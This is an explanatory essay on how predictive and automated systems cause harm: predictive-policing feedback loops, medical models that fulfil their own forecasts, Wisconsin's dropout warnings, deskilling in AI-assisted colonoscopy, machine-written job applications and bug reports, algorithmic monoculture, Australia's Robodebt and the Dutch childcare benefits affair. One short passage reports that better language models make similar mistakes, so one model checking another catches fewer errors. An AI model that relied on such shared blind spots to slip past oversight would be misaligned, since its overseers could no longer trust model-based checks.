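In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated how PredPol, a commercial predictive policing system, would direct patrols against drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared its choices with an estimate of drug use based on public health surveys, and the simulated patrols kept returning to the same neighbourhoods. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains why with a model of coloured balls in an urn. Each ball represents a recorded crime, and its colour represents the district. Every day someone draws a ball at random, an officer patrols the matching district,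 and any crime the officer finds adds a ball of the same colour.

Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but A starts with 6 records and B with 4. To keep it short, suppose too that the officer finds one crime on every visit. The first five days might go like this:

| Day | Chance of a patrol in A | District patrolled | Records afterwards (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | A | 7, 4 |
| 2 | 64% | A | 8, 4 |
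| 3 | 67% | B | 8, 5 |
| 4 | 62% | A | 9, 5 |
| 5 | 64% | A | 10, 5 |

Nothing in this process pulls the patrols back towards an even split. Each new record matters less than the one before, so the split eventually settles, but where it settles depends on the starting records and on luck. With these starting numbers, there is about a three in four chance that it will settle with A getting more than half the patrols. Choosing the district by a fair coin toss each morning would have shown that the two districts were the same.

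Small real differences make the problem worse. If an officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in one district and 11 per cent in the other, all the patrols eventually go to the second. Using the Oakland data, Ensign and colleagues compared the two districts with the most recorded incidents. Allocating patrols in proportion to estimated crime would have sent 56.7 per cent of them to one district, but in the simulation all patrols eventually went there.

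Residents' reports weaken the loop because people can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. If these reports and police discoveries count equally, the researchers' formula puts the first Oakland district's share at about 60 per cent, not far from the right answer. As a further correction, they propose that if police spend 90 per cent of their days in one district, the software should discard 90 per cent of the crimes they discover there. This worked in simulation, but it relies on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they go.

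There is less evidence from live policing, and it is more mixed. PredPol's trials in Los Angeles forecast burglary and vehicle crime, which victims usually report, so the loop should have been weaker there than in the drug simulation. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between patrols planned by the software and patrols planned by human analysts. Two of the three researchers had helped to found PredPol. Like the software, the analysts worked from police records, so the comparison could have missed a loop that affected both.

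Chicago police drew up a list of 426 people whom a model had identified as likely to be involved in gun violence. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) found that people on the list were no more or less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it. But they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, possibly because detectives used the list to look for suspects. Police use arrest records to make later predictions. The study shows that a prediction can lead to arrests in a real deployment, but it does not show that those arrests changed later predictions.

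### Accurate models that harm patients

Hospitals often check a deployed model by testing whether it still predicts well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how a harmful model can pass that test.

Their example is a cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to keep it for those likely to live longest. It trains a model on past patients, and the model correctly forecasts shorter survival for people with fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre therefore withdraws the treatment from the patients it helps and continues to give it to those it does not. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

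| Tumour growth | Patients | Alive at six months when everyone was treated | Treatment under the new policy | Alive at six months under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 100 | 60 | Radiotherapy | 60 |
| Fast | 100 | 40 | None | 20 |

Twenty more people die within six months, yet the model's AUROC, the accuracy measure used in the Michigan sepsis study, rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model ranks patients better because the policy has widened the gap between the two groups.

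A calibration check would show that the model forecast 40 per cent survival in the second group and only 20 per cent survived. But if the centre then retrained the model, the new forecast would be 20 per cent, matching the outcome, and the centre would go on withholding a treatment that works. Like the bank's 8 per cent, the new forecast would be stable and would help to cause the result it predicts.

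van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved a result that is surprising at first. In their simplified setting, if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it has not improved anybody's treatment. Either the treatments stayed the same or the changes made no difference to the outcome, because otherwise the old forecasts would no longer fit. The proof assumes that the model sorts patients into two groups and that the hospital had previously treated everyone or no one. The researchers used no patient data, so their work shows that such harm is possible under ordinary conditions but not how common it is.

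Researchers have measured a similar effect in intensive care, where doctors made the predictions themselves. After a cardiac arrest, doctors sometimes withdraw life support within three days because they expect severe brain damage. The patient then dies, and nobody can learn whether the expectation was right. Elmer and colleagues (2016) compared such patients with similar ones whose life support had continued. They estimated that 26 per cent of the patients whose life support was withdrawn early would otherwise have left hospital alive, and that 16 per cent would have done so in reasonably good condition. The true figures could be lower, because the doctors may have seen signs of damage that the researchers' data lacked. A model trained on these patients' records would learn to predict death for similar patients.

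### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A prediction that prompts effective care can look wrong afterwards. Suppose a hospital's model gives each of 100 patients a 40 per cent chance of readmission, nurses visit all of them at home, and only 20 are readmitted. An auditor comparing the forecast with the outcome would conclude that the model had overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital then retrained the model on the new results, these patients might fall below the threshold for a visit, and their readmissions would rise again. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that AUROC can fall for the same reason, and suggest that poor results like the Epic sepsis model's might sometimes reflect successful treatment.

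Kaiser Permanente, an American health care provider, has measured the effect of such a warning. It introduced an automated alert for patients at risk of sudden deterioration at its northern California hospitals, a few hospitals at a time. Escobar and colleagues (2020), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared patients whose scores reached the alert threshold at hospitals with the system with patients who would have reached it at hospitals still without it. After adjustment for other differences, patients at the hospitals with alerts were 16 per cent less likely to die within 30 days. An auditor who looked only at those hospitals could have mistaken some of the saved lives for false alarms. Kaiser could tell the difference because it had a comparison group whose doctors never saw the warning.

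People can also defeat a prediction by changing what it measures. Colombia's government used a points formula to identify poor households, and those scoring below a cutoff qualified for benefits. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) found that once local officials knew the formula, far more households scored just below the cutoff than just above it. This gap was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that officials did much of the manipulating. The formula didn't use machine learning, but the same thing can happen to any score that people understand and care about.

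Gaming differs from a successful warning because the outcome that matters may not improve. Kaiser's patients did survive, but a Colombian family with a lower score was no poorer than before. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who gamed a score by changing details such as their number of open credit lines, and assumed that these changes did not affect whether the applicants repaid. The financial records were real, but the researchers chose how strongly applicants would react. Other models derive the reaction from what people want and how hard it is for them to change, as *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains. Either way, someone has to measure real behaviour before the model can forecast how much gaming a new score will cause.

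### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's schools provided a large real-world test of whether predicting an outcome could help prevent it. From 2012 to 2023, the state ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each middle school pupil to estimate their chance of graduating from high school on time and label them low, moderate or high risk. Schools were supposed to help the high-risk pupils first, so if the system worked, those pupils would be more likely to graduate on time than it had predicted.

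In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined about 215,000 pupils. The system sorted them well by risk. Nearly 97 per cent of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70 per cent of the high-risk group.

These rates do not show whether the labels helped anyone, because the groups were different to begin with. The researchers therefore compared pupils whose scores fell just either side of the line between moderate and high risk. These pupils are almost alike except for the label, so a sudden difference in graduation rates at the line is probably the label's effect. Among 1,888 pupils close to the line, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. But the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a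 fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the study is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a worthwhile gain of 5 points.

The scores also underestimated pupils' chances of graduating. Among groups of pupils of whom 80 per cent graduated, the system had given White pupils a chance of about 35 per cent and other pupils about 60 per cent. Successful warnings would produce an error in this direction, but an effect of around 5 points is much too small to explain gaps of 20 to 45 points. Because the system underestimated White pupils more, a school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would have helped White pupils before others who were equally likely to drop out.

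The effect may have been weak because schools received scores without instructions for acting on them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state did not prescribe a response and kept no systematic record of what schools did. Another possibility is that the label helped some pupils and discouraged others. Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee pupil, told The Markup that calling children high risk meant "you're not even giving them a chance" (*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023). Nobody has measured how often the label discouraged pupils, and the comparison at the threshold shows only the net effect.

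Wisconsin was not unusual. An earlier trial by the US Department of Education randomly assigned 73 schools in three Midwestern states to receive an early warning system or not. After a year, schools with the system had slightly less chronic absence but no change in suspensions or low grades.

Perdomo and colleagues concluded that Wisconsin hardly needed predictions about individual pupils. The state could have chosen which pupils to help about as well by using facts about their schools and districts, such as size, budget and average family income. Five schools accounted for 10 per cent of the state's dropouts, and the state could have found those schools without a model.

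## Harms from how people adapt and from many systems at once

A retraining loop can arise with only one model and the people it scores. Other harms arise because people change their habits once they have a tool, or because many people separately make the same sensible choice. Merton concentrated on organised action and set aside the combined effects of people acting without a common plan, such as the traffic jam that forms when many drivers each choose the quicker road.

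The French sociologist Raymond Boudon made these combined effects, which he called perverse effects, his main subject in a book published in English in 1982 as *The Unintended Consequences of Social Action*. *Nécessaire mais non suffisante* (Favre, 1980) defines a perverse effect as an unintended and unforeseen result of adding up what individuals do. Boudon's best-known work, on schooling, showed how pupils' separate decisions, made from different starting points, can add up to inequalities that nobody expects or wants (Tena-Sánchez, 2014, *Raymond Boudon*).

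Such a case can arise even when everyone understands their own situation. Suppose 100 good jobs go to the best-educated 100 of 200 school leavers. Anyone just below the cutoff can get one of them by studying for another year. But if all 200 do so, the same 100 people get the jobs, and everyone has spent an extra year studying.

The designer of a single product will struggle to foresee these total effects. A test before launch usually measures what a few users gain while everyone else behaves as before, so it can't show what happens when everyone has the product. The people harmed may never have used it. The total effect also depends on how many competitors sell something similar, and one company holding back would change little.

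Researchers can measure these effects by varying how many people in each place get help. Crépon and colleagues did this with job counselling for young graduates in France and reported in 2013 that those who got counselling gained partly at the expense of those who did not. A software company can rarely run an experiment on whole labour markets, but one with hundreds of millions of users can see much of the combined effect after launch, so it has less excuse for overlooking it than any one of Boudon's pupils.

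### Doctors who get used to AI

Adaptation can also do harm inside a single workplace. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes power stations, chemical plants and aircraft in which a computer does the routine work, while the operator watches it and steps in when it fails. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge less easily when they seldom need it. An operator who has spent years watching may therefore have become inexperienced by the time an emergency requires more skill than usual.

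Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor an automated process effectively, since even a motivated person can't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. She feared that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their operators had learned by running the process manually, and that the next generation would not have those skills. She proposed, among other remedies, that operators control the process themselves for a short period in every shift.

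A 2025 colonoscopy study seemed to find this kind of loss among doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer. AI tools help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

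*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the examination date determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

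| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the tool arrived | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the tool arrived | On | 734 | 25.3% |

In examinations without AI, detection fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and the result held after adjustment for patients' age and sex. A trial that compared only the last two rows would show a gain of 2.9 points with AI, although both rates are below the rate before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way. However, the fall from 28.4 to 25.3 per cent was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that patients examined with AI were worse off than before.

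The study has serious weaknesses, many of which its authors list. It compared two periods without random assignment. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The reason for examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per examination did not change.

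Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the heavier workload could explain the fall in detection. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. His suggestion about habits fits an earlier experiment, in which Troya and colleagues (2022) found that doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was marking polyps.

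van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal, call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to something else, which is harmless unless the tool fails or misleads them. They recommend scheduled periods of work without AI. But the Polish doctors already had such periods. Nearly half of their examinations after the tool arrived were without AI, far more practice than Bainbridge's short period in every shift, and those were the examinations in which detection fell. Either practice without AI is a weaker remedy than it sounds, or the cause was something other than disuse. Replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors said that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed rigorous trials.

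A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, this was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent afterwards, which was no different from their starting rate after adjustment for the patients they saw.

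Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so reliance on the tool may fade once doctors stop using it. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a decline in skill. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, and this group took about two years to reach it, long enough for ordinary learning to hide some decline. The count also left out the smallest polyps. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in doctors' performance without AI over three years at one Japanese centre where only half the rooms had the tool. That arrangement is closer to the Polish one, but three years is also long enough for learning to hide some decline.

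An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study of medical AI, the Polish one. Overall, the evidence for a permanent loss of skill is weak. The evidence that experienced doctors may look less carefully on days without AI is somewhat better, but it comes from one study with a confounded comparison.

If the loss is real, people had foreseen it in general terms. Bainbridge described the mechanism 38 years before the Polish centres installed their tool, and the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy warned of deskilling from AI in its 2019 guidelines. The Polish researchers told The Hospitalist that they had thought there might be a small effect and had assumed experienced clinicians would be less affected, so the effect's size and whom it affected surprised them, but its direction did not. A hospital that installs such a tool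 now can reasonably judge the risk small, but it can't call it unforeseeable. It can also record its doctors' detection rates before installing the tool, because it can't measure that baseline afterwards.

### Cover letters that anyone can write

A tool can also change what an employer can learn from other people's work. A cover letter written for a particular job used to be useful evidence because it took effort. Suppose such a letter takes a good programmer 20 minutes and a weak one, who has to look up half the terms, two hours. If a chance at the job is worth an hour's work, only the good programmer writes one, and the employer is right to prefer people who do. Economists call the letter a costly signal. Once AI can write it in a minute, both programmers send one, and the employer can no longer use the letters to tell them apart.

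In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this idea with applications on Freelancer.com, where employers post jobs and workers bid for them. They used a language model to score how closely each application fitted the job posting. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers with better-tailored applications before AI writing tools arrived, but not afterwards.

This change alone does not show who lost work, because the market was also changing in other ways. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model in which workers differ in ability, choose how much effort to put into an application and set a price. Employers see the application and the price but not the ability. The researchers fitted the model to data from before AI, then simulated the same market with written applications that revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the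 top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often.

These figures depend on the model's assumptions, one of which is that applications become completely useless. Employers may find other signals, such as a short paid test. A letter was also always an imperfect measure of a programmer, since some good programmers write badly or in a second language.

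Help with writing can benefit the people who get it. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, describe an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market. Employers hired jobseekers who were offered writing help 8 per cent more often, and showed no sign of being less satisfied with them. The help mostly corrected errors, which may let employers see ability more clearly, whereas a tool that writes a whole cover letter imitates effort. Because the experiment compared people who had help with people who did not, a company that ran only this kind of test would see its users doing better but could not tell how much of their gain would remain once every applicant had the same help.

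### Bug reports and the people who read them

Writing that takes little effort to produce makes letters less informative in the job market, and it can also exhaust the people who have to read it. A small team maintains curl, a free data-transfer program that a very large number of devices and websites rely on. In 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which paid people who reported security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. More than 15 per cent of the reports had been real in earlier years, but fewer than 5 per cent were in 2025, and the project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

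Stenberg had described the workload the previous summer in *Death by a thousand slops*. The security team had seven members, and each report occupied three or four of them for between half an hour and three hours. If three people spend an hour each on a report, the team spends about 20 hours reading for each real flaw when 15 per cent of reports are real, and 60 hours when 5 per cent are. The sender may have spent five minutes with a chatbot. Sending the report makes sense for somebody who might win a payment, and the chatbot's developer sees only a user asking for help finding a bug, which is often useful.

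AI was probably not the only reason the share of real reports fell from 15 to 5 per cent. Stenberg estimated in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI slop, his term for worthless machine-written text. Adding that fifth to the usual mix would have lowered the share only to 12 per cent. Either he failed to recognise many of the AI reports, or people were also sending more bad reports that they had written themselves.

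Better AI did not remove the burden either. In autumn 2025 a researcher who used AI tools with care sent curl a long list of genuine faults, which led to about 50 fixes. By April 2026 Stenberg said that the slop had largely given way to a flood of reports, many of them really good, and that he was spending hours a day on them. Good reports make curl safer, but the same few people have to spend time on them, just as Chicago police officers had to spend time on gunfire alerts.

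Reviewers can sometimes keep up with a large increase in output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. With twice as many changes, a constant share still means twice as many reversals, and some bad code is never reversed because nobody notices it. Even so, the company fared much better than curl.

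The most likely reason for the difference is that the company employs both the people who write code and the people who review it, so a developer who submits bad code annoys a colleague and may hear about it from a manager. Curl's maintainers had to check reports from strangers who lost nothing when they were wrong. Ending the payments reduced the reward for sending a bad report, but it also removed a reason for skilled people to send good ones.

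### Many firms with one algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, also showed that when several firms adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even though the algorithm is more accurate than the judgement it replaces. The term monoculture comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region that grows only one crop, but the harm from a shared algorithm can occur without such a shock.

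Suppose two firms each want to hire one of the same three applicants, one strong and two weak. They choose in random order, and the second firm has to pick from the two who are left. Each firm's own recruiters rank the strong applicant first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 20 per cent. An algorithm does better, with 70, 15 and 15 per cent. The two teams of recruiters make their mistakes independently of each other and of the algorithm. This table shows a firm's chance of hiring the strong applicant:

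| | Other firm uses its recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its recruiters** | 44% | 40.5% |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both adopt it, each has a 42.5 per cent chance, which is worse than the 44 per cent each had when both relied on recruiters.

The loss comes from the second firm's choice. When both firms use recruiters, the first firm to choose hires the strong applicant 60 per cent of the time. In the other 40 per cent of cases it hires a weak one, and the second firm's recruiters then have a 70 per cent chance of preferring the strong applicant to the remaining weak one. That adds 28 percentage points, so one of the firms hires the strong applicant 88 per cent of the time. When both firms use the same algorithm, the first firm hires the strong applicant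 70 per cent of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm uses the same mistaken ranking, so it hires the strong applicant only if the algorithm ranked that person second. That adds 15 points, for a total of 85 per cent.

The result depends on the numbers chosen. If the algorithm ranked the strong applicant first 80 per cent of the time, and second or last 10 per cent each, the total with both firms using it would be 90 per cent, and sharing it would be an improvement. The example also assumes that recruiters at different firms make different mistakes. If they all distrust the same accent or gap in a CV, they are already a monoculture without sharing an algorithm.

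Recent measurements suggest that buying from different suppliers does less to avoid the problem than one would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has three wrong answers and models choose among them at random, they should agree about a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a second model becomes less likely to catch the ones that remain.

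Shared errors matter most to the people who are wrongly rejected everywhere. Suppose ten firms each wrongly reject 10 per cent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is one in 10 billion. If they all use the same algorithm and the same cutoff, the chance is one in ten. Each firm's error rate is 10 per cent in both cases, so no firm could detect the difference from its own records.

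## Harms that were foreseen and allowed

In other cases, an organisation's own records contained a warning before the launch. If the people in charge knew of the warning and went ahead anyway, the harm was a permitted outcome in de Zwart's sense.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is unusually well documented because two inquiries with powers to compel evidence examined who knew what. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, often without good evidence that they owed it. A simple program compared two sets of income records, divided an income total by a number of fortnights and applied fixed rules. Nobody could blame an opaque model, because the program did not use machine learning and anyone who knew how the benefits worked could have followed the arithmetic.

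### How averaging created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid them, had the earnings that recipients declared, while the tax office had the earnings that employers reported, often as one total for the year. When the two did not match, DHS used the Robodebt program to tell the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, could not explain it or confirmed the employer's total, the program spread that total evenly over the period and treated the result as fortnightly earnings.

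Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above $100 in that fortnight. Maria earns $1,200 in each of three fortnights, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the next three, in which she earns nothing. Her employer reports only the total of $3,600, so the program divides it by six and treats her as having earned $600 every fortnight.

| Fortnight | Maria's earnings | Benefit she correctly received | Earnings the program assumed | Benefit the program thought she was due | False overpayment |
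|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200 | No claim | $600 | No claim | None |
| 2 | $1,200 | No claim | $600 | No claim | None |
| 3 | $1,200 | No claim | $600 | No claim | None |
| 4 | $0 | $500 | $600 | $250 | $250 |
| 5 | $0 | $500 | $600 | $250 | $250 |
| 6 | $0 | $500 | $600 | $250 | $250 |

Maria owes nothing, but the program calculates an overpayment of $750 and adds a 10 per cent penalty, for a debt of $825. If the same pattern lasted a full year, with 13 fortnights in work and 13 out of it, the false debt would be $3,575. To cancel it, she might need payslips from five years earlier, although the DHS website had said people needed to keep them for only six months.

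Averaging is reliable only for people whose earnings hardly change, and few recipients had such steady earnings. According to The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, fewer than 3 per cent of people on youth payments and about 5 per cent of those on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income over a financial year. Among people whose income varied, more than 80 per cent had periods when it differed from their average by more than $200 a fortnight.

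DHS had sometimes used averaging before, usually after a compliance officer had contacted the recipient and the employer. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way. Under the new scheme, DHS planned 866,857 reviews and expected to do most of them without an officer.

### From the first legal advice to the last debt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reconstructed the scheme's history. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints her overview. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* recounts that DHS officials set out the idea in a June 2014 minute that did not identify the law as an obstacle. Later that year the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, asked its lawyers, who replied that averaging might not be consistent with the law because the law required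 actual fortnightly income. A policy adviser added that a debt calculated from an average might be wrong. Both warnings were in writing before the scheme produced any debts.

In a February 2015 briefing, DHS told ministers that DSS had advised the scheme would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February and agreed that the departments should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March officials had drafted a budget proposal stating that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way DHS assessed income would stay the same. A cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March, with expected gross savings of $1.1 billion.

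A pilot began in April 2015, with staff doing by hand what the program would later do. About 60 per cent of the people they wrote to did not respond, and staff used averages to raise debts against them. This was good evidence that the full scheme would treat most people the same way. But DHS went ahead without properly evaluating the pilot, and left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. In September 2016 it expanded from a limited release of about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week.

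Within three months, newspapers had reported many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and one report described a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the responsible minister in December 2016 explaining the fault in averaging. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averages, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point.

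Ministers defended Robodebt instead. The Department of Social Services obtained new advice from an in-house lawyer that averaging income was acceptable "as a last resort", but the lawyer cited no statute or case. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the debts it raised were accurate given the available information. For the next two years ministers and officials used his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

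Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where several members ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. DHS recalculated the debts of the people who had won, but it neither challenged the rulings nor followed them in other cases. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent DSS draft advice that averaging was not permissible. DSS did not have the advice finalised or act on it, and the scheme ran for another 15 months.

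Two recipients finally forced a decision by going to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averages could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income, and on 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averages alone. It later cancelled $1.751 billion in debts and refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people. Counts of the people affected differ. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, put the number with illegitimate debts at about 433,000, while Prime Minister Anthony Albanese referred to more than 500,000 victims in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

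The government settled a class action in November 2020. In 2025 it agreed to pay another $475 million, after the recipients' lawyers reopened the case with evidence the Royal Commission had uncovered about what officials knew.

### What the anti-corruption investigation found

Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter. The NACC declined to investigate in 2024 but reconsidered after its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out its conclusions, which it reached on the balance of probabilities.

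| Person | Allegation | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, DHS general manager | Misled DSS in February 2015 by telling its officials that the scheme would not use averaging | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Mark Withnell | Misled the cabinet committee | Not established, since he may have come to believe that no legislation was needed |
| Serena Wilson, DSS deputy secretary | Misled the Ombudsman at a preliminary meeting in January 2017 | Not established |
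| Serena Wilson | Misled the Ombudsman in written replies in February and March 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert, senior DSS official | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, DHS chief counsel | Kept quiet about the scheme's unlawfulness in 2017 and overstated the case for it in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, DHS secretary | Was involved in misleading the cabinet committee, and kept legal advice and a consultant's report from reaching the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
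| Scott Morrison, minister | Knew that the proposal would mislead Cabinet, or dishonestly avoided finding out | No corrupt conduct |

Wilson's written replies at first left out the 2014 legal advice. When the Ombudsman asked for it, she approved an answer she knew was misleading, which said that DHS had since changed the scheme to meet DSS's concerns. The NACC did not refer her or Withnell for prosecution, because the law does not allow prosecutors to use key admissions the two women had made to its investigators. NACC (2026) also made no recommendations, on the grounds that the government had already carried out relevant ones from the Royal Commission.

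The two inquiries disagreed about how much of the error was honest. Holmes did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the revised proposal no longer relied on averaging or no longer needed legislation. The NACC accepted that two of the scheme's designers honestly saw no difference in principle between automatic averaging and the older practice of averaging after a full investigation. It found "profound ignorance" of social security law in the branch that built the scheme, as well as a rushed timetable and a superior who put unreasonable pressure on staff. The case therefore involved ignorance, error and immediate interest as well as deliberate deception.

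A person cleared of corruption may still have done wrong or foreseen the harm. The NACC agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms and noted that serious maladministration is often not corruption as the law defines it. It quoted the judge who approved the 2020 settlement, who thought "one should usually choose a stuff up" over a conspiracy.

Three ministers, Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, responded for the government in *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, thanking the NACC and promising to table the sealed chapter. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, wrote that the investigation had cleared him of misleading Cabinet and shown that his evidence about a long-standing practice of averaging was not untrue. The NACC did find that such a practice had existed, but left open whether anyone had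 told him about it before the committee met.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

A machine-learning model caused only part of the damage in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. Parents received the benefit in advance and had to account for it afterwards. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the tax authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. For example, a family might have costs of €12,000, receive €10,000 and be able to prove only €1,800 of its own €2,000 share. It would owe about €167 under a proportionate rule, but €10,000 under the all-or-nothing rule. The authority also classed many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which denied them an ordinary repayment plan.

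From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk classification model to choose which applications its staff should check. The model learned from earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and gave each new one a risk score. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) explains that the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch national, and that staff who checked high-risk applications were not told why the model had picked those applications. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority.

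The model was used to select people for checks, but the ruinous demands came from the rules that officials applied afterwards. Some of the best-known cases did not begin with the model. In 2014 the authority stopped the benefits of about 300 families because it suspected their childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote in an internal memo that it had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. Her managers did not follow the advice. The National Ombudsman publicly recommended compensation that August, but the government did not agree to pay these families until late 2019. Palmen's memo became public only in 2020.

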